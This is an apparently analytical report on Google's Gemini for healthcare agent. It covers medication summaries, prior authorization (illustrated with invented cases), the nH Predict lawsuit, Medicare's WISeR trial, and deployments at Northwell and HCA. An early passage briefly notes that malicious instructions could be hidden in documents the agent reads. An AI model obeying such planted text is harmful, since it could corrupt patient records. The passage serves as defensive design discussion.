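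The limit prevents the agent from deleting an allergy, ordering a test or adding a false diagnosis to the record. It also offers some protection if someone hides malicious instructions in a document the agent reads, because the agent cannot follow an instruction to alter the chart.

It does not prevent harm from a bad summary. If the agent misses the hospital's chart, the specialist may plan the injection without knowing about the apixaban. Clinics normally ask patients about blood thinners before such an injection, and that conversation might be the last chance to catch the error. If the nurse copies the wrong 10 mg dose into Epic, the chart will contain the same false entry that an agent with write-back might have made, but under the nurse's name.

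Staff can also spread a mistake outside the chart. The general Gemini agent works in e-mail and chat, so a nurse could easily forward an incorrect medication summary to a colleague who never sees the sources.

Heymann (2026), of the market research firm Galen Growth, notes that OpenAI's link to Epic is also read-only, but that Epic's own Ask Art and the Chart Chat tool from Ambience, which makes ambient scribes, can act on what they find. So this kind of software doesn't have to be read-only. Read-only access gives a hospital a safer way to start, but staff have to enter some data by hand, which introduces typing errors.

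### What Google has not published

As of early December, Google appears to have published no accuracy tests for Gemini for healthcare. Hospitals therefore cannot tell from public information how often the agent misses a medicine, reports a conflict that does not exist or cites a source that does not support its finding. Google also seems not to have explained several parts of the design:

- how the agent matches one patient's records across systems, and what it does when a match is doubtful
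- how it decides that a task is simple enough for a cheap model, and whether staff can see which model produced an answer
- whether it warns staff when missing permissions or a failed connection have left a summary incomplete
- how its memory handles facts about patients

Kurian (2026) wrote in *Gemini at Work 2026* that Gemini, the general agent, carries the same memory, skills and controls across Google's office software. Shared memory is convenient for a manager's preferences, but a remembered medicine list becomes wrong as soon as a doctor changes a prescription, so the agent should read the chart again each time it needs clinical facts.

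Tests of Google's other models would not settle these points. Google does not appear to have said, for example, that Gemini for healthcare uses MedGemma 2. Even excellent results for a single model would not cover the connectors, patient matching and skills, where several of the errors in the woman's case began.

Hospitals in the preview can test the agent themselves. A hospital could run it on 200 old charts in which pharmacists had already found a conflict between medicine lists, and count how many conflicts it missed. Even if it missed none, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a health system that sees 1,000 patients with such conflicts a month, that would mean up to 15 missed conflicts a month.

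## Prior authorization, from the doctor's request to the insurer's decision

Prior authorization is the clearest case where a provider and a payer could use Gemini for healthcare on the same decision. The provider's agent would prepare the request, and the payer's agent would organise it for a reviewer. Google has sold software for this work since 2023, when it launched a tool that turned unstructured records into structured data (Google Cloud, 2023). Google said then that an authorization took ten days on average, a figure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

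This case, including the insurer's policy, is invented. A 68-year-old man has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. He takes methotrexate, the usual first drug, but his hands are still swollen. His rheumatologist wants to add infliximab, which a nurse infuses into a vein. The man's Medicare Advantage plan, a form of Medicare run by private insurers, requires approval for the drug.

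### Preparing the request

A nurse at the clinic asks the agent to prepare the request. The agent first has to find the right policy, because an insurer may have one set of criteria for employer plans and another for Medicare Advantage. If it picks the wrong policy, the request will be bad even if the agent searches the chart perfectly.

The agent then looks for evidence on each criterion:

| Plan's criterion | Evidence in the chart | Agent's finding |
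|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis by a rheumatologist | Clinic note from January | Met |
| Moderate or severe disease, scored in the last three months | Score in the moderate range in September | Met |
| 12 weeks of methotrexate at 15 mg a week or more, unless the patient cannot tolerate it | Prescriptions since March | Met |
| Negative tuberculosis test in the last 12 months | Negative test 14 months ago | Out of date |

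Infliximab can reactivate dormant tuberculosis, so the plan requires a recent test. The nurse orders one, and it comes back negative two days later. Without the agent's warning, the clinic might not have learned that the earlier test was too old until the insurer denied the request.

The methotrexate finding is wrong, however. The man has taken the drug for seven months, but he started on 10 mg a week. His doctor raised the dose to 15 mg on 4 May and cut it back on 22 June, so he spent only seven weeks at the required dose. The agent counted from the first prescription. It cites a real prescription, and the nurse submits the request without noticing the mistake.

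### Reviewing it at the insurer

The insurer's agent compares the documents with the medical policy and links each finding to its source. It marks the methotrexate criterion as unmet and lists the dates of each dose. The insurer's nurse cannot approve the request on that evidence and passes it to a physician, who denies it.

The physician sees only what the clinic sent, which doesn't explain why the dose fell. The policy makes an exception for patients who cannot tolerate methotrexate, so a well-written skill would suggest asking the clinic about the reduction before anyone refuses the request. A payer could just as easily write a skill that lists unmet criteria and never checks for exceptions. A person would make the decision either way, but the two skills would probably lead to different numbers of denials.

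### Drafting the appeal

The clinic's nurse gives the denial letter to the agent, which searches for the reason for the lower dose. It finds a blood test from 19 June showing liver enzymes at three times the upper limit of normal. A note of a phone call three days later records the rheumatologist's instruction to return to 10 mg. The agent drafts an appeal that cites both documents and the policy's exception. The rheumatologist checks and signs it, and a different physician at the plan approves the drug.

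The rheumatologist has to check the draft's wording as well as its sources. Writing that methotrexate had "failed" at the required dose would make the request more persuasive, but the chart doesn't support it because the patient never completed a full trial at that dose.

Both documents were already in the chart when the clinic sent its first request. An agent that had read the exception properly could have included them and prevented the denial, which would have helped the man more than a quick appeal.

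### Twenty minutes per request

Physicians complete about 40 prior authorizations a week, which take around 13 hours of physician and staff time, according to the AMA. Two in five physicians employ staff who work only on prior authorizations. A request takes about 20 minutes on average, though a simple renewal may take much less and a case with an appeal, like the man's, much more. Because the 13 hours include both doctors' and staff time, they don't show how much time an agent could save doctors.

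The AMA surveyed 1,000 practising physicians in December 2025, according to *Prior auth continues to crush physicians* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026). The survey relies on the physicians' own estimates, which may be as unreliable as the estimates of EHR time that researchers have compared with logs. O'Reilly's *Survey quantifies time burdens of prior authorization* reports that an older edition of the survey included only physicians who provided at least 20 hours of care a week and handled some authorizations. If the AMA still selects respondents that way, its average is too high for physicians as a whole.

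The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization, and its respondents have an interest in the result. Still, the workload has been steady across editions of its survey. O'Reilly reported 37 requests a week, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians’ prior auth burden* later reported 39 requests and 13 hours of work, the same number of hours as now.

In the AMA's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*, 26% of physicians said prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. The survey is weaker evidence on harm because it relies on each doctor's judgement of what caused the event.

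Almost a third of surveyed physicians (32%) said payers often or always deny their requests. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023, or about 6%, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Both figures can be right, because the 32% is a share of doctors, based on their general impressions, while the 6% is a share of requests.

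### Whether faster paperwork means faster care

If an agent halved the time per request, a physician's 40 weekly requests would take about six and a half hours instead of 13. The clinic would benefit even if no patient got treatment sooner.

Faster drafting doesn't shorten the patient's wait for tests or for the insurer's decisions. The man with arthritis waited two days for his tuberculosis test, and his plan then had up to three days to decide on the request and up to seven to decide on the appeal. Faster drafting helps most when requests sit in a queue at the clinic, or when better preparation prevents a denial.

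The clinic's saving would disappear if requests doubled to 80 a week. That could happen if cheaper review led payers to require approval for more services, since the cost of reviewing requests gives them a reason to require it only for expensive or often misused ones. Doctors might also order more treatments that need approval once asking for it becomes easy. However, insurers reported in April that they had cut prior authorizations by 11% under a voluntary pledge, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth*.

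Appeals are more likely to increase, because few people make them now. According to Potter, patients and providers appealed only about 12% of the Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That works out to about 384,000 appeals and at least 307,000 reversals, while about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged.

Suppose agents led people to appeal 24% of denials instead of 12%, and the success rate fell to 60% because the extra cases were weaker. Payers would then reverse about 461,000 denials, about 50% more than before. Many patients would get care that their plans should have approved. Payers would also have twice as many appeals to read, and would probably use agents to read them.

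Providers and insurers already spend heavily on disputes over authorization. Northwell's chief executive told Gioino that about 400 employees there do nothing but fight denials. OpenAI also offers an agent for authorization work. Six in ten physicians in the AMA survey worry that AI will increase denials. A provider's agent does little to address that worry, because it can't control how the insurer uses its own agent.

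### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-documented dispute about algorithms and denials involves UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, one of Google's launch customers. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a prediction tool called nH Predict, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024. The tool is separate from Gemini for healthcare, and Google does not appear to have said what Optum will use its agent for.

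nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Families of Medicare Advantage members sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians to end coverage. The lead case is that of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

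UnitedHealth denies the allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage on grounds of medical necessity, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. The memorandum also states that coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorization reviews since May 2023.

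The same memorandum describes how the tool could also affect denials indirectly. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their review of a patient's continued stay. At that review, they either approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. An early predicted discharge could therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier chance of denial, even if the physician never sees the prediction. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the news outlet STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, they had a strong reason to follow the prediction.

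UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and its software together, so the increase cannot show how much the software contributed.

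The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99,800 denials could be much lower. Critics often cite 90% as nH Predict's overall error rate, which overstates the evidence, but the reversals still suggest that some patients who never appealed lost care they were entitled to.

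No court has decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the tool's development, staff incentives and the company's internal AI review board, but not the source code.

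The case is still at the evidence stage, and the court has not certified it as a class action. UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court let the company add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because at a hearing on 1 September the judge extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

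Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Cigna faces a separate suit over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, CMS began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) that requires it for more than a dozen procedures, including epidural steroid injections for back pain. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

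The argument for the trial is that traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for ordering more of them. Yaver (2026) explains this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* before criticising the programme. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" so far.

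The contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. This gives them a financial reason to deny requests. CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard works only if patients appeal. If they appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage members did in 2023, contractors would lose payment on only about one denial in ten.

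AI also did not guarantee quick decisions in the first months. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Ohio, Innovaccer's portal was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month. These failures were largely administrative, and a better language model would not have prevented them.

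The letters came from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September and over 800 more in October. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the September release. EFF says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson notes that the contractor letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care. The clearest figures on delays come from 16 hospitals in Washington state. They reported in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks.

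WISeR could run until the end of 2031, but Congress may stop it sooner. The Senate rejected a repeal in a party-line vote in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Decision deadlines and the 2027 interfaces

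The main federal rule on prior authorization is CMS-0057-F, which CMS issued in January 2024. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on the federal insurance exchange. Since January 2026, most of these payers, but not the exchange plans, have had to decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Payers must also give a specific reason for each denial and publish yearly figures on their decisions.

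The rule excludes drugs, so it does not cover the man's infliximab. His deadlines come from older Medicare Advantage rules. Employer plans follow a separate federal regulation:

| Request | Standard deadline | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Infused drug under Medicare Advantage | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Scan or procedure under Medicare Advantage | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Care under an employer plan | 15 days, with one possible extension | 72 hours |

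CMS-0057-F also requires payers to offer new electronic interfaces based on FHIR by 1 January 2027. One will let a provider's software check whether a service needs prior authorization and which documents the payer requires, then send the request and receive the decision. Others will share patients' data with the patients themselves, their providers and their next insurer.

The authorization interface should make an agent's first step more reliable, because the payer's system will supply the requirements for the patient's plan and the agent won't have to search for a policy document. Someone will still have to find the evidence in the chart. Google will gain no lasting advantage from the interface, because any vendor can use it. Clinics may have to keep using portals and faxes for infused drugs, which are also excluded from the interface.

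### Who may deny a request

Medicare Advantage rules require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity. Several states have written similar requirements with AI in mind:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care on medical grounds. An AI tool may not base its findings solely on data about groups of patients.
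- Texas's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, prohibits automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly".
- Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial personally and use independent judgement.

Google's payer workflow appears to comply with the California and Arizona laws, as long as the reviewer actually makes the decision. Compliance in Texas is less certain, because if an agent marks a criterion as unmet and a physician agrees after a brief look, a court might have to decide whether the software partly made the denial.

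These laws also leave out many patients. They would not protect the man with arthritis, because federal law generally overrides state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage. They generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly instead of buying insurance.

The value of requiring human review also depends on how careful the review is. Insurers have promised that a qualified clinician will examine medical denials, but the AMA's *Latest prior auth survey shows promised reform remains elusive* reports that only one in four physicians said this happens. An agent that organises a case well could give the reviewer more time to think about it, or just make it easier to sign off without a close look. An insurer could find out which by recording how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the agent.

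## Northwell Health and its scattered patient records

Northwell Health, one of Google's seven launch customers, is replacing most of the software that holds its patients' records. On 7 May 2025 it merged with Connecticut-based Nuvance Health. The combined organisation has 28 hospitals, about 1,100 outpatient sites and doctors' offices, and more than 105,000 employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Northwell posts 1.2% operating margin in 2025*. It treats over three million patients a year, according to Abridge (2025). Abridge supplies Northwell with an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note.

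Northwell took in $20 billion in 2025 and kept $248 million, or 1.2%, as operating income, down from 1.6% the year before. It blamed staff shortages, inflation and pressure from payers. With so little margin, Northwell has good reason to look for savings in administration.

### More than 30 record systems

Northwell agreed in March 2023 to move to Epic. In *Northwell selects Epic to deliver next-generation electronic health record*, Northwell Health promised a single patient record at every site. Epic is replacing software from Allscripts, whose Sunrise system Northwell had under contract through 2027, according to Pennic's *Northwell to Deploy Epic Enterprise EHR Platform Across System* (2023). The project will cost $1.2 billion, nearly five times Northwell's operating income for 2025.

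Northwell's patient records are scattered mostly outside its hospitals. *Inside Northwell’s $1.2B plan to unify 30+ EHRs with Epic*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in spring 2025 the hospitals already shared one record system, but the outpatient practices used more than 30. About 5,000 physicians and at least 1,500 other clinicians worked in those practices. The article predates Northwell's merger with Nuvance, so it may not cover the Nuvance hospitals.

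Northwell finished its first large switch to Epic in late 2025 and scheduled the second for 30 May 2026 in its Central Region on Long Island, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. Northwell's finance chief, Michele Cusack, had said the second switch would move 40,000 users at once.

It is unclear whether that wave went ahead on time. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals going live on Epic in 2026, by state* includes Kaleida Health in Buffalo, which switched to Epic on 30 May, but not Northwell. Northwell's absence is weak evidence of a delay, because the list also omits UPMC in Pittsburgh, which had planned a large switch that spring.

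Northwell will probably run its old and new systems side by side into 2027. According to *‘Rip the Band-Aid off’* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic's founder, Judy Faulkner, now favours switching a whole organisation at once, because a gradual move needs temporary arrangements that keep changing. During a gradual move, a patient's history can be split between the old software and the new.

An agent that reads several systems could be especially useful in those years. But Sunrise is not among the EHRs that Google has named, so the agent might not be able to read the old hospital record directly.

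Northwell may have a way around this. In 2022 it chose Google Cloud as its preferred cloud and planned to build a platform there to bring its data together (HIT Consultant, 2022). If that platform holds a copy of the Sunrise records, the agent might be able to read it, but a copy updated only overnight would miss a scan from the same evening.

### What Northwell has disclosed about Gemini

Public information confirms that Northwell is a launch customer, but little else. Northwell and Google do not appear to have disclosed which hospitals use Gemini for healthcare, how many staff have access, which of the five skills they use or what Northwell pays, or to have published any results.

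Their earlier collaboration gives some idea of what Northwell wants. It covered online scheduling, automated dealings with payers and summaries of medical information, according to Hospital Management. The last two overlap with the new product's skills for prior authorization and patient histories. The 2022 plan went further, with recommendations that would connect facts from different records and help clinicians decide what to do next.

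Northwell's chief executive, John D'Angelo, discussed the launch with Gioino. He explained why he wants such a tool but did not say what it has done at Northwell so far.

### D'Angelo's argument

D'Angelo, an emergency physician who became chief executive in October 2025, blames scattered information for unnecessary care and part of the growth in health costs. He said he often treated emergency patients without their history, although he knew it existed somewhere. "I'm either playing detective or I just have to assume," he told Gioino. A doctor in that position might order a CT scan without knowing the patient had already had four for the same condition.

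He also said that for every 10 minutes with a patient, a doctor spends 20 on the computer, documenting the visit and looking up old data. That ratio matches the time-and-motion study that the AMA summarises. Henreid and colleagues found a much smaller gap between computer time and patient time during emergency physicians' shifts, but including the computer work done afterwards would bring the ratio for an eight-hour shift close to two to one.

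D'Angelo's 20 minutes include both searching and writing. An agent that finds old records could shorten the search, and Abridge's scribe is meant to shorten the writing. If Northwell's doctors spend less time on computers over the next year, it will be hard to tell which product is responsible.

His third complaint is about insurers. He calls the roughly 400 employees whose only job is to fight denials "a big labor cost". Northwell spent $12.6 billion on salaries and benefits in 2025, or about $120,000 per employee. At that average, the 400 would cost $48 million a year, although the true figure is probably lower because the average includes doctors. That $48 million is about 0.2% of Northwell's expenses but almost a fifth of its operating income.

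### What a 90% success rate can show

D'Angelo said that these employees overturn more than 90% of the denials, but he did not say whether he meant all denials or only the ones Northwell contests. If payers issued 10,000 denials and Northwell contested 6,000 and won 5,400, it would have overturned 90% of the contested denials but only 54% of the total. The 4,000 it did not contest might include many correct denials, as well as claims too small to be worth the effort.

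A reversal also doesn't prove that the payer made a mistake. A reviewer may refuse a request because a test result is missing, then approve it once the hospital sends the result. That refusal was reasonable given the available evidence, and the hospital could have avoided it. A 90% reversal rate includes both these cases and cases where the payer had everything it needed and refused anyway.

The figure does suggest that contesting denials is worthwhile for Northwell, and that both sides spend a lot of staff time on care the insurer eventually pays for. The agent could reduce that waste mainly where the first request was missing a document.

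If the agent worked well, the success rate might even go down. Suppose it prevented 3,000 of the denials that Northwell would have contested and won. Northwell would contest the remaining 3,000 and win 2,400 of them. Its success rate would drop from 90% to 80%, even though its staff would have half as many disputes to handle.

### Studies of record exchange and repeat scans

The best evidence for D'Angelo's point about CT scans comes from research on health information exchange, the sharing of records between separate organisations. *Does Health Information Exchange Reduce Redundant Imaging?* (Lammers, Adler-Milstein and Kocher, 2014) used emergency department records from California and Florida for 2007 to 2010 to study patients who had a scan and then visited an unaffiliated emergency department within 30 days.

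The second department repeated 14.7% of the CT scans. Joining an exchange was associated with a drop of 8.7 percentage points in the chance of a repeat CT, and with similar or larger drops for ultrasound and chest X-rays. The margin of error for CT ran from 2.7 to 14.7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. The study recorded whether a hospital had joined an exchange, but not whether a doctor had opened the patient's outside record.

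Vest, Kaushal and colleagues (2014) studied actual use of an exchange around Rochester, New York, in *Health Information Exchange and the Frequency of Repeat Medical Imaging*. They found that 5% of scans were repeated when someone had looked the patient up in the exchange within 90 days of the scan, compared with 8% otherwise. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a repeat were 25% lower when the exchange had been used. But doctors who look up old records may also be more reluctant to order scans, which could account for some of the difference.

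A randomised trial avoids that problem. Overhage, Dexter and colleagues ran such a trial at two Indianapolis emergency departments (*A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Clinical Information Shared from Another Institution*, 2002). Providing outside information cut charges by $26 per visit in one department and did not change them in the other.

Doctors with better access to past results sometimes order more tests. In *Giving Office-Based Physicians Electronic Access to Patients' Prior Imaging and Lab Results Did Not Deter Ordering of Tests* (2012), McCormick, Bor and colleagues analysed 28,741 office visits from a 2008 national survey. Doctors who could see earlier imaging results on a computer ordered new imaging at 18% of visits, compared with 12.9% for doctors who couldn't. The survey can't establish why. Practices that bought such systems may already have been keener on imaging, or easy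 viewing may have made doctors more inclined to order scans.

Savings may also come from sources other than scans. In *The Financial Impact of Health Information Exchange on Emergency Department Care*, Frisse, Johnson and colleagues (2012) estimated that an exchange in Memphis saved $1.9 million a year across 12 emergency departments. They attributed 97.6% of this to fewer hospital admissions, which leaves less than $50,000 for everything else, including avoided tests.

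*Despite the Spread of Health Information Exchange, There Is Little Evidence of Its Impact* (Rahurkar, Vest and Menachemi, 2015) reviewed 27 studies and found some benefit in 57% of the published analyses. But of the six articles with the strongest designs, two found benefits, three found no effect and one found harm.

This research suggests Northwell can reasonably hope for fewer repeat scans, but the evidence for lower total costs is much weaker. All of the studies predate TEFCA and AI agents. Outside records are easier to get now, so a new tool has less to add, but the exchanges in these studies couldn't read a long chart and pick out the relevant scan.

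### Why an old scan may not prevent a new one

Suppose a man who has had kidney stones before comes to a Northwell emergency department with severe pain in his side. He has already had several CT scans in different places. Doctors might still order another scan for a number of different reasons, and the agent would help with only some of them.

Northwell may be unable to obtain the record. One of the man's scans might be at an independent imaging centre that shares nothing with Northwell, or in another hospital's system under a misspelt name. The agent could not read that scan, because its connectors give it only the access Northwell's staff already have. An agreement with the imaging centre or better patient matching would help more than the agent. New York requires its hospitals to connect to a statewide exchange, so this obstacle is probably smaller there than in the older studies.

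Northwell may also have a record that nobody finds in time. A Northwell urologist might have ordered a scan in March, and the report might now be in the practice's old EHR or among 200 scanned documents. A doctor with a full waiting room may not look for it. In Memphis, staff opened the exchange in only 6.8% of emergency visits. An agent that searched before the doctor came in could help a lot, if it had a connector to the right system.

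Finally, the doctor may find the report and decide not to rely on it. The March report describes a 4 mm stone in the left kidney, but it can't show whether the stone has since moved and blocked the flow of urine. The doctor might also want to see the images, which often do not travel with the report. *Outside Imaging in Emergency Department Transfer Patients* (Sodickson, Opraseuth and Ledbetter, 2011) covers patients who arrived at a Boston hospital with earlier scans on a CD. Patients whose CDs loaded successfully had about 17% fewer scans afterwards than patients whose CDs failed.

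Gemini for healthcare can give the date and source of the March report, which helps the doctor judge it. But the scan is eight months old, so the doctor may well be right to order a new one. Northwell does not appear to have published how many of its repeat scans have each of these causes, so outsiders can't estimate how many the agent might prevent.

### Who would keep the savings

Avoiding a CT scan does not necessarily save the hospital money. Suppose a scan costs $1,000, and the man's insurance pays 80% after he has met his deductible. Without the scan, he saves $200 and his insurer saves $800. Northwell loses $1,000 in income. It might save only $150 in supplies and staff time, because it has to pay for the scanner and most of the staff anyway. (The prices are invented.)

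If the payer had agreed to a fixed amount for the man's care, Northwell would save the $150 without losing income. It could also benefit if the scanner was busy and another patient could use the slot. The man avoids a dose of radiation whatever the payment arrangement.

Northwell and insurers have opposing financial interests in denials. If the agent helps Northwell win more approvals, the hospital collects more and the insurer pays more. Some patients get care they would have gone without, but higher payments can raise premiums. Fewer disputes would save staff time for both the hospital and the insurer, and that part of the saving would not come at the other's expense.

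Families would notice a saving mainly through their premiums. Gioino cites the 2026 employer survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The average family premium in an employer plan rose 5% to $28,303, while wages rose 3.7%. Workers pay $7,471 of that premium and employers pay the rest. The workers' contribution rose by $621, or 9%, which is nearly half of the total increase in the premium.

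Lower costs at Northwell would reduce premiums only if Northwell accepted lower prices from the insurer or provided less care that the insurer pays for. The insurer would then have to pass the saving on, and the employer would have to share it with its workers. Federal law encourages insurers to pass savings on by generally requiring them to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement or pay rebates. That rule doesn't cover employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and no comparable rule requires hospitals to cut their prices.

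Cutting paperwork would also save little per person. If Northwell no longer needed any of its 400 denial staff and gave the entire $48 million to its patients, each would get about $16 a year, which would hardly affect a $28,303 premium. Better records might save more by preventing admissions, as in Memphis.

### What Northwell would have to measure

Northwell could test D'Angelo's argument, but several of the figures it might use will change for other reasons:

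| Hoped-for benefit | What to count | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repeat scans | CT scans of the same body part within 30 days, wherever the patient had them | Epic's own exchange of records |
| Less computer time | Logged EHR minutes per visit, including after the shift | Abridge's scribe, and staff getting used to Epic |
| Fewer denials | The share of all requests and claims that payers refuse at first | New rules at a large payer |
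| Lower spending | Total payments per patient, from insurer and patient together | New prices in insurance contracts |

A comparison of 2025 with 2027 would therefore show very little. A randomised trial in emergency departments that already use Epic would be more informative. Among patients who had a recent CT scan elsewhere, the agent could prepare summaries for a randomly chosen half, while doctors searched for the other half's records as usual. Both groups would have the same EHR, scribe and insurers.

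If doctors normally repeat 14.7% of scans, as in California and Florida, a trial with about 2,500 patients in each group would give Northwell a good chance of detecting a drop to 12%. The trial would need more patients if Northwell assigned whole departments to each group instead of individual patients. Northwell would also need insurance claims or data from the state exchange to count repeat scans done at other hospitals.

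Reviewers would have to separate unnecessary repeat scans from sensible ones, preferably without knowing which patients had a summary. Northwell should also count patients who went home without a scan and came back within a week with a serious condition that a scan would have found, because an agent could reduce repeat scans by making doctors too confident in old results.

For denials, Northwell would need to publish the number of requests, first refusals, appeals and reversals, as well as the staff hours and the money recovered. The hours would show whether the agent reduces the work of those 400 employees or they use the time it saves to contest more denials.

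## HCA Healthcare and Highmark Health, two long-standing Google customers

Northwell has not yet published results, but two other launch customers have used Google's AI long enough to report results from earlier projects. HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit US hospital chain, was testing a Google language model with nurses by August 2023. Highmark Health, which owns both an insurer and the Allegheny Health Network (AHN) hospitals, began working with Google Cloud in December 2020.

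### HCA's data and its tool for shift handoffs

HCA runs about 190 hospitals and handles more than 47 million patient encounters a year. Its chief transformation officer, Michael Schlosser, said in an interview with KFF, *AI at Scale* (2026), that HCA had built a "data lake house" on Google Cloud, a central store where it organises data from its many systems for analysts and AI models. HCA was also deploying Healthcare Data Engine by March 2024, according to Google Cloud.

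HCA's best-known Google project is Nurse Handoff. When a 12-hour shift ends, the outgoing nurse has to tell the incoming one what matters about each patient. HCA's nurses do this about 60,000 times a day, usually from memory, handwritten notes and whatever they can find in the EHR.

The app reads the chart and drafts a report for the next nurse. HCA instructs the model to focus on changes in medicines and vital signs, laboratory results, the patient's concerns and the response to treatment, according to Google Cloud (2023). The nurse sees the EHR and the draft side by side on a mobile screen and can add notes during the shift. Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes citations that link the draft to the chart. If a patient's blood pressure fell after a new painkiller, for example, a good report would mention the fall, the drug and the time of the next check.

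HCA corrected the tool over dozens of rounds. In each round, nurses held mock handoffs using real patient data without names and marked everything wrong with the drafts, then engineers revised the system. A later trial in eight hospitals produced about 7,000 comments, including many requests to organise the information differently.

The rollout has been slow as a result. HCA had the tool in two hospitals in March 2024, according to Healthcare Brew's *HCA Healthcare pilots Google AI to aid handoff documentation* (2024), and in eight by late 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025). By May 2026 it had reached 12, or about 6% of HCA's hospitals. Schlosser said HCA still had to make the underlying data reliable enough for wider use, and expected to expand that summer. HCA does not appear to have reported its progress since then.

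Gemini for healthcare includes a ready-made skill for summarising charts, but HCA's experience suggests that a customer's nurses may still want many changes before they rely on it.

### What HCA has measured about handoffs

HCA's figures on the tool all come from its own staff or systems. Becker's Hospital Review reported the survey result in *Google-powered nurse handoff gains traction at HCA*, when four hospitals were testing the tool.

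| Result | Who measured it | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% of testing nurses found it "somewhat" or "very" helpful | HCA, in an internal survey | None given | Becker's Hospital Review |
| 86% factual and 90% helpful | Nurses testing it at one HCA facility | None given | Google |
| 80% fewer safety reports about handoffs | HCA, from its incident reporting system | Presumably earlier reports | KFF |

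The 86% figure is the closest thing to a public error rate, but Google does not explain the scale. If it means that 86% of statements were correct, a report with 20 statements would contain about three errors. If it is an average of nurses' ratings, we can't derive an error count from it. The figure also predates HCA's move to Gemini. During the five-hospital pilot, the tool ran on Google's MedLM models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool*.

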